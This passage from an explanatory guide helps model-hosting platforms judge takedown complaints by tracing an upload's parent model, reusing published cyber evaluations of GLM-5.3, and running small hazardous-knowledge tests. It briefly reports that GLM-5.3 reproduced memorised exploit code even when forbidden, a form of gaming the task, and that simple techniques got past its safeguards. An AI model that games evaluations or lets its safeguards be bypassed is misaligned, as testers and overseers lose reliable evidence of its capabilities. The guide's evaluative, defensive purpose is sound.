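| 3-bit quantised copy | 0.528 | 0.851 |
| Base model after long further training | 1.441 | 0.430 |
| Model trained to imitate another, and the model it imitates | 1.568 | 0.987 |
| Unrelated models from the same laboratory | 1.568 | 0.779 |
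| Unrelated models from different laboratories | 1.568 | 1.159 |

Long further training can change a model's weights so much that Spanner finds little evidence of where they came from, although the outputs still look related to the original model's. Distillation, which trains a new model to imitate another, leaves no trace in the weights because the new model never contained the old model's weights. Comparing outputs doesn't settle that case either, because unrelated models from the same laboratory can look more alike than a distilled model and the one it imitates.

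One of the two parent declarations that Spanner contradicted may therefore have been correct. The model's name, Llama-3.2-0.5B-Instruct, suggests that it is half the size of its declared parent, and heavy cutting can keep Spanner from detecting a relationship. A reviewer in that position should ask how the uploader made the model smaller before calling the declaration false.

Neither tool can always show which of two related models came first. This matters if, for instance, the complainant says that the upload descends from a model trained for hacking, when somebody actually made the hacking model from the upload. In that case, the upload wouldn't have inherited any of the hacking training.

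*Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell which of two related models is the parent by comparing them with a third model from the same family. If the parent were a town, with one fine-tune due north and another the same distance due east, the two fine-tunes would be at a right angle as seen from the parent. From the northern one, the parent would be due south and the other fine-tune south-east, only 45 degrees apart. The parent is usually the model from which its relatives lie in the most different directions. Across 176 language models, the average cosine between those directions was 0.023 measured from a parent and 0.553 measured from a child. The method identified the parent correctly 95.3% of the time with one extra relative and 99.4% with every available relative. Checking upload dates takes less compute, but the dates are misleading if the upload is a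 late copy of an early model.

### Comparing what the models write

The last check requires running the model, but only briefly. It is useful when the weights have changed too much or are in a format that the other tools can't read. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that gives both models the start of a sentence and checks whether they choose the same next token. The prompts are between five and twenty words long and have no obvious continuation. "To be or not to" would be a bad choice, because nearly every model would continue it with "be".

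The agreement score μ is the share of prompts on which the two models give the same token:

μ = (number of prompts with the same next token) ÷ (total number of prompts)

The score means little by itself, because unrelated models also agree often. In the paper's collection of small models, pairs of separately trained models agreed on 33% of prompts on average. Nikolić and colleagues therefore also compare the upload with control models, which do similar work to the suspected parent but definitely aren't ancestors of the upload. The suspected parent has to agree with the upload more often than every control does, by more than chance would explain.

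Suppose that the disputed upload agrees with its suspected parent on 620 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 410. The scores are 0.62 and 0.41, with an average of 0.515. The test divides the gap between them by the amount of random variation to expect in a gap of this kind:

z = (0.62 − 0.41) ÷ √(2 × 0.515 × 0.485 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 9.4

If the upload were no closer to the suspected parent than to the control, a z of 9.4 would turn up by chance less than once in a billion tests. The reviewer repeats the calculation for every control. Each extra comparison adds another chance of a fluke, so the reviewer applies a standard adjustment, the Holm–Bonferroni method, which sets a stricter limit for most of the comparisons. With ten controls, the smallest of the ten probabilities must be below 0.005, the next below about 0.0056, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. If any probability is not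 below its limit, the test doesn't identify a parent.

The closest control produces the largest probability, so its limit is the easiest to meet. If the other controls were well behind, the suspected parent could have passed with an agreement of only about 45%. The host should therefore check the size of the gap as well as whether the model passed.

Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on two collections totalling over 600 models, none with more than 4 billion weights. With 3,000 prompts, 90–95% of the parents it reported were correct (its precision), and it found 80–90% of the true ones (its recall). Li and colleagues later ran the test on their own 176 models. It found 146 of 160 true relationships and wrongly reported a relationship in one of 2,400 unrelated pairs, for a precision of 99.3% and a recall of 91.3%.

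In the collection of smaller models, raising the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 increased recall from 56% to 77% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%. The test picks up weaker similarities as prompts are added, and some of these come from shared training data rather than descent. Choosing prompts on which the known models tend to disagree works better than adding more. Nikolić and colleagues used this method to cut the number of prompts from 3,000 to 500 with about the same accuracy.

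Those figures come from a search for the parent among many candidates. When the test was used instead to confirm or reject a single suspected parent, its precision was close to 100%. That is closer to checking a complaint that names the parent, but the wrong parents in the test were picked at random. A mistaken complainant will usually name a plausible parent, such as another model from the same laboratory, so a host should expect more errors.

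The results depend heavily on the choice of controls. With only four random controls, precision fell to 55% in the collection of larger general-purpose models and below 10% in the more varied collection of small ones. If the suspected parent writes code and none of the controls do, almost any coding model will look like its child. Conversely, a control that descends from the suspected parent can hide a real relationship, because it will match the upload nearly as often as the parent does.

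The most troublesome false matches are between models trained on similar data. Pythia-410m and pythia-410m-deduped come from separate training runs on nearly the same text, and neither descends from the other. They agree on 62% of prompts, the same score as in the worked example. If one were the upload and the other the suspected parent, and the closest control agreed on only 41%, the calculation would still give a z of 9.4, and the host would wrongly conclude that one descended from the other. Ritch measured a distance of 1.55 between the weights from the same two training runs, which is almost as large as the distance between unrelated models. If the outputs match but the weights don't, a host should suspect shared data, distillation or long retraining before it reports a parent.

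This test identifies only the closest parent, but a merged model has more than one. The method in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) returns a list instead. When two of 50 candidates were true relatives, the list included both 96% of the time and averaged 2.1 models. A host can then compare the weights of the few models on the list.

The compute needed is modest. The upload produces one token per prompt, and the host can store the answers from the parents and controls and reuse them for later complaints. The main expense is a machine large enough to load the upload. All of these checks work best when nobody has tried to hide a model's origin. *Stemma* (2026), which presents another output-based test, explicitly assumes this.

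### Why a wrong parent is worse than an unknown one

Bin Adil and Aamir regard a false accusation as the worst mistake their tool can make, so they set its thresholds to miss some relationships rather than report false ones. This is the right choice for a host too. If the host misses a parent, it has to judge the model by other, slower means. If it names the wrong parent, it will rely on evaluations of an unrelated model, and its conclusions will look well supported. It may also publicly accuse an uploader of copying or lying, and repeat the mistake for every model made from that upload.

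Failing to identify a model's parent can still do harm if that parent is known to be dangerous, because the uploaded model then escapes attention. This happens mainly when the host treats "no match" as a sign that the model is safe or original. If the host records the origin as unknown, the complaint stays open and the host can test the model directly.

A dispute in South Korea shows how quickly an accusation can spread. On 1 January 2026, Seokhyun Ko, who runs PsionicAI, wrote on LinkedIn that Upstage had derived its model Solar Open 100B from the Chinese model GLM-4.5-Air. Ko's evidence was that some of the two models' LayerNorm weights, which rescale the signals inside a model, were 96.8% similar, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. The next day, Upstage's chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, showed about 70 industry and government officials training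 logs and saved versions from the model's development at a briefing. Digital Today reports that Kim called the similarity "a statistical illusion".

This kind of evidence can mislead because developers usually start these weights at 1 and training often leaves them fairly close to it, so these weights can be very similar in two unrelated models. A figure of 96.8% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated models score. The two sides settled the matter within days, but Upstage had the records and the staff to answer overnight, and a hobbyist whose model is removed from a hosting platform may have neither.

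A high score can also be real evidence without settling a dispute. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between weight patterns in Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied copying. Bin Adil and Aamir write that people argued about the number for days before seeing that unrelated models scored roughly 0.3 to 0.7. By then the group's analysis had gone offline, and no neutral party could repeat it.

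A host that relies on a match should give the uploader the score, the scores of unrelated models, and the exact files and software version it used, so that the uploader can rerun the comparison or point out a better explanation. The host should say that the weights are consistent with derivation from the other model, which the evidence can support, rather than that the uploader copied it, which is also a claim about what a person did. If two methods disagree, or the best match is only suggestive, the host should leave the parent model blank.

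## Using evaluations that others have published

Once the host knows the parent model, it can look for tests of that model published by a better-funded group. For claims about exploits or weapons, these tests are often the best evidence the host will get.

If the disputed upload is a derivative of GLM-5.3, few small hosts will have a machine that can load it. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that the model has 700 billion weights, which would need 1.4 terabytes of memory at 16 bits each. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports 320 billion, which would still need 640 gigabytes.

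Testing a model is expensive. Japan's AI Safety Institute ran GLM-5.3 once on each of 41 exploit-building tasks, which took about 74 hours and an estimated $679 in usage fees, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026). A host would probably pay more to test a derivative, because no company is likely to offer a hobbyist's fine-tune at pay-per-use prices. The host would have to rent hardware and set up the test, then repeat the process for the next complaint. The parent model's published result is free, and the host can reuse it for every derivative to which it applies.

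### Four evaluations of GLM-5.3

Zhipu AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. The company held back the weights for two weeks of safety work because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Four outside evaluators published results in September and October.

Most of the numbers come from ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks built around known flaws in V8, the part of Google Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model writes attack code and submits it to a scoring tool, which runs the code and records how much control it gained. A model gets the maximum of 16 points on a task for arbitrary code execution, meaning an attacker could make the program run any code. A convincing description of an attack earns nothing, so scoring doesn't depend on judging whether an answer looks right.

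The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. The model averaged about 9.8 points when CAISI gave it three tries at each task and kept the best. CAISI described it as the most capable open-weight model yet for cyber tasks, but estimated that it was about four months behind the leading American systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

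Anthropic followed on 29 September with a comparison of GLM-5.3 and its own Claude Mythos Preview, which it had released only to selected users because of what the model could do. GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). The total of 410 is consistent with ten attempts at each of the 41 ExploitBench tasks. The gap is too small to mean much, because two equally able models would differ by at least this much about half the time if the attempts were independent.

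The third evaluator, the security company Irregular, tested GLM-5.3 on longer attacks, using the official weights and 13 scenarios based on real incidents. In each scenario, the model had to choose a route through a simulated network and recover when a step failed. GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 at least once and refused none (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). This was Irregular's strongest result for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten, though on a somewhat different set of scenarios.

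In the first run by Japan's institute, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points, compared with 2.80 for its predecessor, GLM-5.2. The records showed that GLM-5.3 had never called the scoring tool in 32 of the 41 tasks, so any exploit it had written in those tasks received no points. The institute then changed three settings that control how the test software handles a model's reasoning, such as whether it feeds earlier reasoning back to the model. In the results it published on 30 October, GLM-5.3 averaged 8.34 points, GLM-5.2 averaged 3.37, and Claude Opus 4.8, included for comparison, had 5.22. The institute doesn't know which of the three changes raised the scores.

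A host that saw only the first number would have concluded that GLM-5.3 was close to harmless. Before relying on a surprisingly low published score, a reviewer should check whether the evaluator investigated why it was low.

### How far to trust them

None of these evaluators is entirely disinterested. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and sells access to closed models, so it gains if customers and governments come to distrust open ones. In its post, Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never worked against safeguarded Claude models, a comparison that favours Anthropic's own products. CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China over AI. Irregular is in the security business, where alarming findings attract attention. Japan's institute has the least obvious stake. It is part of a public agency for information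 technology and wrote its report partly to help organisations decide which flaws to patch first.

Zhipu has an interest too, since a high score helps to sell the model. It reported about 8.70 on ExploitBench, which falls between the Japanese and American figures. CAISI's figure is the highest, probably in part because CAISI kept the best of three attempts. A model that succeeds at a task in 12% of attempts has about a 32% chance of succeeding at least once in three. The higher figure is arguably more relevant to a takedown request, because an attacker can also try again.

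Anthropic's result is also consistent with the others. In Japan's test, GLM-5.3 achieved arbitrary code execution in 7 of 41 single tries, or 17%. With so few tries, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 31%, which includes Anthropic's 12%.

Evaluators' interests show more in which models they compare than in what they measure. Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, the model that had worried it in the spring, and found them nearly level. CAISI compared GLM-5.3 with the best American models and found it four months behind. Both can be right, since Mythos Preview came out roughly four months before GLM-5.3. Alexander Barry of the research group Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months using a broader index of cyber tests (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). A host deciding on a takedown request can mostly ignore these gaps. It needs to know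 what the model can do, and a model half a year behind the best may still do a lot of damage.

The platform also has to check what a percentage is a percentage of. Anthropic reported that in an earlier round of ExploitBench, Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws (51%), counting a flaw if the model succeeded under either of two sets of instructions. The later figure for the same model is 14% of attempts, and a complainant could accurately quote either.

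The agreement is weaker evidence than four independent confirmations would be. CAISI and Japan's institute used the same 41 flaws, and Anthropic seems to have used them too. All 41 were already public, so GLM-5.3's training data may have included the fixes, or even working exploits. Irregular found signs of this in a separate test, in which models had to find flaws that the testers had planted in open-source code. Code that GLM-5.3 had memorised contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. The model repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when Irregular explicitly forbade it.

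Memorised code weakens the evidence that GLM-5.3 can find unknown flaws. It matters less for known flaws, because a remembered exploit works as well on an unpatched computer as one the model worked out. A more serious limitation is that ExploitBench runs V8 by itself, without the sandbox that separates a real browser's web pages from the rest of the computer. An exploit that earns full marks would still have to escape that sandbox.

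Together, the evaluations support a claim that GLM-5.3 can write working attack code for some known flaws and can occasionally carry an attack through a simulated network, and that it will do so with little resistance when asked. If a request cites these tests as evidence that the model can break into an up-to-date computer, the host should tell the complainant that the tests don't support that claim.

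Blanco also cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who pointed out that by 6 October nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Lambert considers this a reason not to ban open models. But the weights had been out for less than six weeks, and attackers rarely announce which tools they used, so the absence of attributed attacks is only weak evidence about whether the model has caused harm, and it is no evidence about what the model can do.

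### What a derivative keeps

All four evaluators tested GLM-5.3 itself, but the request is about a model derived from it. How safely can a host assume that their results apply to the derived model?

For ordinary abilities, there is good evidence that lineage helps to predict performance. Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, collected the results of 2,934 models from Hugging Face on six general benchmarks and tried to predict the missing ones. Their method gives each model a short list of numbers, u, that describes what it is good at, and gives each test question a similar list. It combines the two lists to predict whether the model will answer the question correctly. In simplified form, it looks for the lists that make this total as small as possible:

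total = (sum of squared prediction errors) + λ × (sum of ‖u_parent − u_child‖² over all parent–child pairs)

The second part penalizes differences between the abilities assigned to a parent and its child, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. A new fine-tune with no results has no prediction errors, so the method gives it the same list as its parent. A new merge of two models gets the midpoint between its parents' lists. Predictions that used lineage in this way matched the real results better than predictions made without it.

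A host that applies the parent model's evaluation to a derivative is guessing that the derivative is about as dangerous as its parent. That guess is usually good, because most people who fine-tune a model want a slightly different assistant. But an average over thousands of ordinary derivatives is a poor guide to the rare one deliberately trained to attack computers, the kind complainants worry about most.

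The host hardly needs statistics to assess some derivatives. Neither rounding a model's weights nor removing its refusals gives it new skills, so a quantised or safeguard-stripped copy should be about as skilled as its parent. GLM-5.3 already attempted every attack in Irregular's scenarios, so removing its refusals can't make it much more likely to help with that kind of work. A stripped copy may still be more convenient for someone who doesn't know how to get around the safeguards in other settings.

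### What further training can add

GLM-5.3 shows how much a parent model's result can mislead. According to eWeek, Zhipu says it built GLM-5.3 on the same base as GLM-5.2 and that all the improvement came from additional training. In Japan's tests, the average score rose from 3.37 for GLM-5.2 to 8.34 for GLM-5.3, and the number of tasks on which the model reached the highest tier of control rose from zero to eight.

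Anyone who had judged GLM-5.3 by the published evaluations of its close relative, GLM-5.2, would therefore have been badly wrong. In July, CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model did best on short technical tasks, solving three that needed several steps of exploitation. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* placed it level with closed models from four to seven months earlier. As late as 2 October, Japan's institute used its GLM-5.2 results to report that the spread of advanced exploit-writing to open models was still limited. GLM-5.3 had been out for over a month by then, and the institute published the GLM-5.3 scores four weeks later.

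Few uploaders could do what Zhipu did, because training a model of this size on difficult tasks takes a large cluster of processors and staff who know how to use it. It is more useful for a host to know what a smaller effort can achieve. The evidence on that is more reassuring, though some of it is getting old.

Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it studied how dangerous the worst modified version might be. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make it in biology and in hacking. In both fields the result was still weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of risk. The modified version may have been slightly better at biology than other open models of the time, but it did not substantially advance what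 open models could do.

OpenAI had a reason to welcome this result because it wanted to release the model. But it had far more money and expertise than a typical uploader, so its failure to get further is informative. The finding applies to one family of models and the training methods of mid-2025. Zhipu's improvement a year later came from a different model and budget, so a host shouldn't treat OpenAI's result as a general limit on what fine-tuning can add.

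A second line of work starts from models that never learnt the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data, trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, and then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times better than existing methods that add safeguards after training. So a small amount of fine-tuning doesn't easily supply knowledge that the base model lacks.

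The protection is incomplete because the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. A derivative with a search tool might therefore give help that its parent couldn't give from memory. A host relying on a parent's filtered training data should check whether the uploader has packaged the derivative with such a tool.

Results for biological models are less reassuring. Evo 2 is an open model that reads and writes genetic sequences instead of text. Its developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes (which include people, animals and plants) out of the training data so that the model would work poorly with them. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) trained it further on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans, as described in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*. The retrained model was better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen. It also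 gained some ability to recognise variants of the Covid-19 virus that escape the immune system, although the new training data did not include that virus.

That ability was slight. The score was 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and recognising a variant falls far short of designing a virus. Still, the experiment restored part of an ability that the developers had tried to leave out. This doesn't contradict the work on filtered text models, since the two teams used different kinds of model and measured different things. For a host, a parent's safe result is therefore not enough to clear a derivative trained on the data that the parent's developers withheld.

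The purpose and amount of fine-tuning matter more than the fact that someone did it. The model card may describe the training data, and the comparison of weights that identified the parent model gives another clue. If the weights have moved much further from the parent's than is typical for a fine-tune, somebody has probably done a lot of training, and the host should try to find out why. Small changes are less informative, because a short course of well-chosen training can alter behaviour without moving the weights far.

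### When the parent's result applies

| The disputed model | How the host can use the parent's result |
|---|---|
| An unchanged copy | As a result for the model itself |
| A quantised copy | The same, though heavy compression may have made the copy weaker |
| A safeguard-stripped copy | As a result for its abilities, but not for how often it refuses |
| A fine-tune or adapter for an unrelated purpose | As a floor, and probably a good estimate |
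| A fine-tune or adapter trained for hacking or on hazardous biological data | As a floor only |
| A merge of specialised models that nobody has evaluated | Not at all for the specialised skill |
| A model trained to imitate the evaluated one | Not at all, because it never contained that model's weights |
| Any derivative of a parent that nobody has evaluated | There is no result to use |

The parent model's score is a floor in the sense that it estimates what somebody could get out of the fine-tuned model's weights with a little effort. The fine-tuned model may score lower, because fine-tuning can make a model worse at things its maker didn't care about. A railway company's ticket assistant, for example, might well do worse than its parent on ExploitBench. The estimate is more reliable when the fine-tuning was light. The parent's own score may also be too low, so the host should never treat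 it as a ceiling.

The result also has to be for the right version and the right kind of harm. Zhipu's training made clear that a test of GLM-5.2 can't stand in for a test of GLM-5.3. The four evaluations of GLM-5.3 don't help with a complaint that one of its derivatives gives advice on biological weapons. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did, but the platform can't use that finding instead, because it concerns refusals.

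Suppose the upload is a 4-bit copy of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed. Without running anything, the host can record that the original builds working exploits for some known browser flaws, and that there is no reason to expect this copy to be much different. The host still has to decide whether removing one copy would help while the original stays up. If the uploader had instead trained GLM-5.3 on hacking tasks, the host could record the same finding as a minimum and say that it doesn't know how much more the model can do.

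Merges are harder to judge. If someone merges a GLM-5.3 fine-tune for hacking with one for customer service, the evaluations of GLM-5.3 give a rough idea of what the shared base can do, but they don't measure how much of the hacking skill survived the merge. The midpoint in the lineage calculation is only a guess, because a merge can be better or worse than both parents at a particular task.

The most common problem is that nobody has evaluated the parent model, because public evaluators concentrate on the strongest models. For example, CAISI and the UK institute have jointly tested Kimi K3, which did better than GLM-5.2 in their preliminary cyber tests. Hardly anyone fully evaluates a model with 8 billion weights. The host can sometimes infer a small model's limits from a bigger model's failure. GLM-5.2 did not reach the highest tier on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, so an ordinary model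 from the same period with about a hundredth as many weights probably wouldn't either. This inference doesn't hold if somebody has trained the small model specifically for the task, in which case the host has to run some tests itself.

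## Running a small set of capability tests

Suppose the complaint concerns a fine-tune with 8 billion parameters. Nobody has evaluated its parent model, and the model card mentions training data about hacking. In an afternoon, a host with one GPU can ask both models a few thousand multiple-choice questions and count how often each refuses harmful requests. These tests can show whether the fine-tune knows much more about attacks than its parent, which is often what the complaint depends on, but they can't show whether it could break into a network.

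### Public tests of hazardous knowledge

Most of these tests derive from WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy). *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presented 4,157 four-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, which cost over $200,000 to develop. Later papers count 1,273 biology questions and 408 chemistry questions.

A public quiz on making weapons would help attackers, so the questions cover knowledge close to the dangerous kind, such as an earlier step in the same research or one component of a weapon. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the team removed sensitive and export-controlled material.

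WMDP measures whether a model has background knowledge relevant to an attack. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help much, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* adds that many of the questions resemble a science quiz more than real laboratory work. This may be because the benchmark was also meant to test methods for making models forget hazardous information.

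Random guessing would score 25% on the biology questions, but O'Brien and colleagues, who trained models on filtered data in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%. They removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. A host should use this smaller set, because a model could score 50% on the full set with little knowledge of biology.

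Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores on the full question sets for CWM, a coding model with 32 billion weights, and three other open-weight models.

| Model | Biology (%) | Chemistry (%) | Cybersecurity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4 | 76.5 | 70.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3 | 73.3 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2 | 65.9 | 69.0 |
| CWM | 78.1 | 64.6 | 63.6 |

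Closed models of the same generation did about as well. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) reports scores of 84% for biology and 66% for chemistry. The best score on the cybersecurity part rose from 68.9% to 88.0% in a year, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*.

These tests no longer separate the strongest models well. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks in biology benchmarks are no longer informative, and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult ones. In Meta's results, for example, Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b were level on WMDP's biology questions. But on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory troubleshooting, Maverick scored 27.3%, gpt-oss-120b 40.7% and human experts 22%.

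Meta lists the virology test as private, so a small host may not be able to run it. Public alternatives include BioLP-Bench, in which a model must find the mistake that would make a laboratory protocol fail, and ProtocolQA, which has 82 similar questions. Epoch AI doubts that ProtocolQA reveals much about misuse, because the mistakes in its protocols are artificial and an attacker could look up the correct versions.

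WMDP is still useful for small models because their scores have more room to rise. The unfiltered 6.9-billion-parameter model in *Deep Ignorance* scored only about 50% on the biology questions, so a fine-tune of a similar model could score much higher if its training had added a lot of knowledge.

For cyber complaints, a quiz of cybersecurity knowledge is a poor guide to whether a model can hack. Of the four models Meta tested, Llama 4 Maverick had the best quiz score and gpt-oss-120b the worst. When Meta gave the same models 40 practical hacking challenges from the public Cybench collection, gpt-oss-120b solved the most (11) and Llama 4 Maverick the fewest (7). A gap of four challenges could be luck, but the result gives a host no reason to treat a good quiz score as evidence of hacking ability.

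### Comparing the derivative with its parent

The host should give the derivative and its parent model the same questions and look at where their answers differ. If only the derivative takes a knowledge test and scores 72%, the host can't tell whether the derivative's maker added anything, because the parent might have scored 72% too.

Any single score has a margin of error, because another set of questions would have given a slightly different result. For a share p of correct answers on n questions, the usual 95% margin is:

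margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For a score near 50%, this gives about ±10 percentage points with 100 questions and ±3 with 1,000. Meta's published margins are similar: about ±2 points for 1,273 questions, ±4.5 for 408 and between ±6 and ±8 for 101. The formula somewhat understates the margin because it treats the questions as independent. *Enough is enough*, a post about the diminishing returns of longer tests, points out that questions in real benchmarks are not independent, so each extra question adds less information than the formula implies.

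Suppose that a parent answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and its derivative answers 720. If the host had used different questions for each model, the margin on the two-point gap would be about ±4 points, and the gap would mean nothing. With the same questions, the host can sort the results like this:

| | Parent correct | Parent wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Derivative correct** | 660 | 60 |
| **Derivative wrong** | 40 | 240 |

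The models did equally well on 900 questions, so only the other 100 can help show which is better. The derivative alone got 60 of these right, and the parent alone got 40. If the models were equally capable, which one got each of these questions right would be like a coin toss. A hundred tosses of a fair coin split 60–40 or more unevenly about 6% of the time, so the derivative's lead is barely distinguishable from chance.

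With 100 questions and the same proportions, the split would be 6 to 4. Ten coin tosses come out at least that uneven three times in four, so this result could easily be due to chance. But chance would produce a split of 75 to 25 on the longer test less than once in a million tries.

Testing both models on the same questions halves the margin of error on the gap between their scores, from about ±4 points to ±2. Even then, the host would need about 2,250 questions, more than WMDP has on biology, for a two-point gain to be three times the random variation. An afternoon's testing can therefore reveal a large gain in knowledge but can't rule out a small one.

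The comparison works only if the host tests both models in the same way. Meta found that CWM did better on written chemistry and biology tests without any general instructions, and that CWM and Llama 4 Maverick sometimes gave answers in the wrong format. If a fine-tune writes "the second option" where its parent writes "B", a marking program that accepts only letters will mark the answer wrong, and the fine-tune will appear to know less than it does. An upload may also come with built-in instructions, so the host should give both models the same ones. If the upload is a 4-bit copy, the host should compare it with a 4-bit copy of the parent, or the result will partly reflect the effect of compression.

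An adapter is the easiest derivative to compare, because the host can run the base model with and without it. A merge needs a comparison with each of its parents, since all its knowledge may come from one of them. If the parent is unknown, the host can use a well-known model of similar size, but the result will be less precise. Two unrelated models that each score 70% might differ on 420 of 1,000 questions, compared with 100 for a model and its parent, which doubles the margin of error.

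A derivative may score higher because it has become better at exams, not because it has learnt about weapons or hacking. O'Brien and colleagues used MMLU, a general test covering 57 subjects, to check whether removing hazardous knowledge had damaged a model's other abilities, leaving out four subjects in biology and medicine. A host can also use ordinary questions for comparison. If the derivative gains five points on both hazardous and ordinary questions, its maker has probably improved the model in general. A gain on the hazardous questions alone is more worrying, though the training data may have included the test itself, since anyone can download WMDP.

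Meta compared CWM with open models that people could already download. CWM did no better than the best of them, so Meta concluded that releasing it was unlikely to add much risk. This is a reasonable way to judge one release, but a host that used it for every upload would gradually accept increasingly dangerous models, because each new model would raise the level of capability the host accepts in the next. Comparing a derivative with its parent avoids this problem because it measures only what the uploader added.

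### What the tests cost

A language model needs roughly two arithmetic operations per weight to process one token. If a thousand questions average 300 tokens each, a model with 8 billion weights needs:

1,000 × 300 × 2 × 8 billion = 4.8 × 10¹⁵ operations

At 10¹⁴ operations a second, a realistic speed for a data-centre graphics processor, this takes 48 seconds. Testing the parent takes another 48 seconds, and the host can reuse the parent's answers when it next receives a complaint about one of the parent's derivatives. Downloading the models, loading them and fixing the marking program will take far longer than the test. At about $1.80 an hour, the rate implied by Ritch's estimate, renting a processor for the whole afternoon might cost less than $10.

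This assumes the model replies with a single letter. Many newer models write out their reasoning first, and Meta allowed up to 65,536 tokens per answer. If a model with 8 billion weights used all of them on every question, the same test would take nearly three hours at the same speed. In practice it would take longer, because graphics processors are less efficient at generating text than at processing text they are given.

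Large models are harder to test because all their weights have to fit in memory. A model with 700 billion weights, stored at one byte each, needs 700 gigabytes. Even a machine with eight 80-gigabyte processors, which few small hosts could afford, has only 640 gigabytes. Storing the weights at 4 bits each would halve the requirement, but the host would then be testing a compressed copy instead of the uploaded model.

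A model can need little computing time but a lot of memory. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 501 billion weights that uses only 23.4 billion of them for each token. The thousand questions would take about two and a half minutes of computing at the same speed, but the host would still need about 500 gigabytes of memory, even if it asked fewer questions.

Tests in which the model acts as an agent, running commands and responding to the results, take much longer. For Cybench, Meta gave each model ten attempts at each of the 40 challenges, with a limit of 15 minutes per attempt. That is up to 100 hours for one model, or 200 to compare a derivative with its parent. A host with enough machines could run many attempts at once. Meta also used ten practice machines from the training site Hack The Box and 12 exploit-writing challenges of its own, which could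 add 55 hours per model. Even one attempt per task can cost far more than an afternoon of running quiz questions. Japan's run of GLM-5.3, which made a single attempt at each task, cost $679.

Agent tests take longer, but their scores are still imprecise. CWM solved 10 of the 40 Cybench challenges, or 25%, with a margin of about ±13 points. Agent tests are valuable because they can show directly that a model is able to break into a test machine, which no number of correct quiz answers would show. If a complainant names one task and supplies a safe way to test it, a small host might reasonably try that task a few times with each model. It should leave full agent tests to better-funded evaluators.

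### Asking fewer questions

Researchers have tried to make tests cheaper by finding the questions that reveal the most. Many rely on item response theory, a set of statistical methods developed for school and university exams. A common version gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The chance of a correct answer is:

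P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (θ − b)))

When a model's ability equals the question's difficulty, P is 50%. The information that the question gives about the model is:

information = a² × P × (1 − P)

A question with a discrimination of 2 provides 1 unit of information about a model that has an even chance of answering it correctly. The same question provides only 0.19 units about a model with a 95% chance, because the tester could have predicted the result. With a discrimination of 0.5, even a well-matched question provides just 0.06 units, so the host would need 16 of them to learn as much as from one well-matched question with a discrimination of 2. A question's difficulty and discrimination can be estimated only if somebody has already given the full test to many other models.

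*tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber et al., 2024) used results from 395 models to shorten several popular tests. It chose 100 of MMLU's about 14,000 questions and used a model's answers to those 100 to estimate its score on the full set. The estimates were off by about 2 points on average, and almost never by more than 4. With 100 questions picked at random, the average error would be about 4 points.

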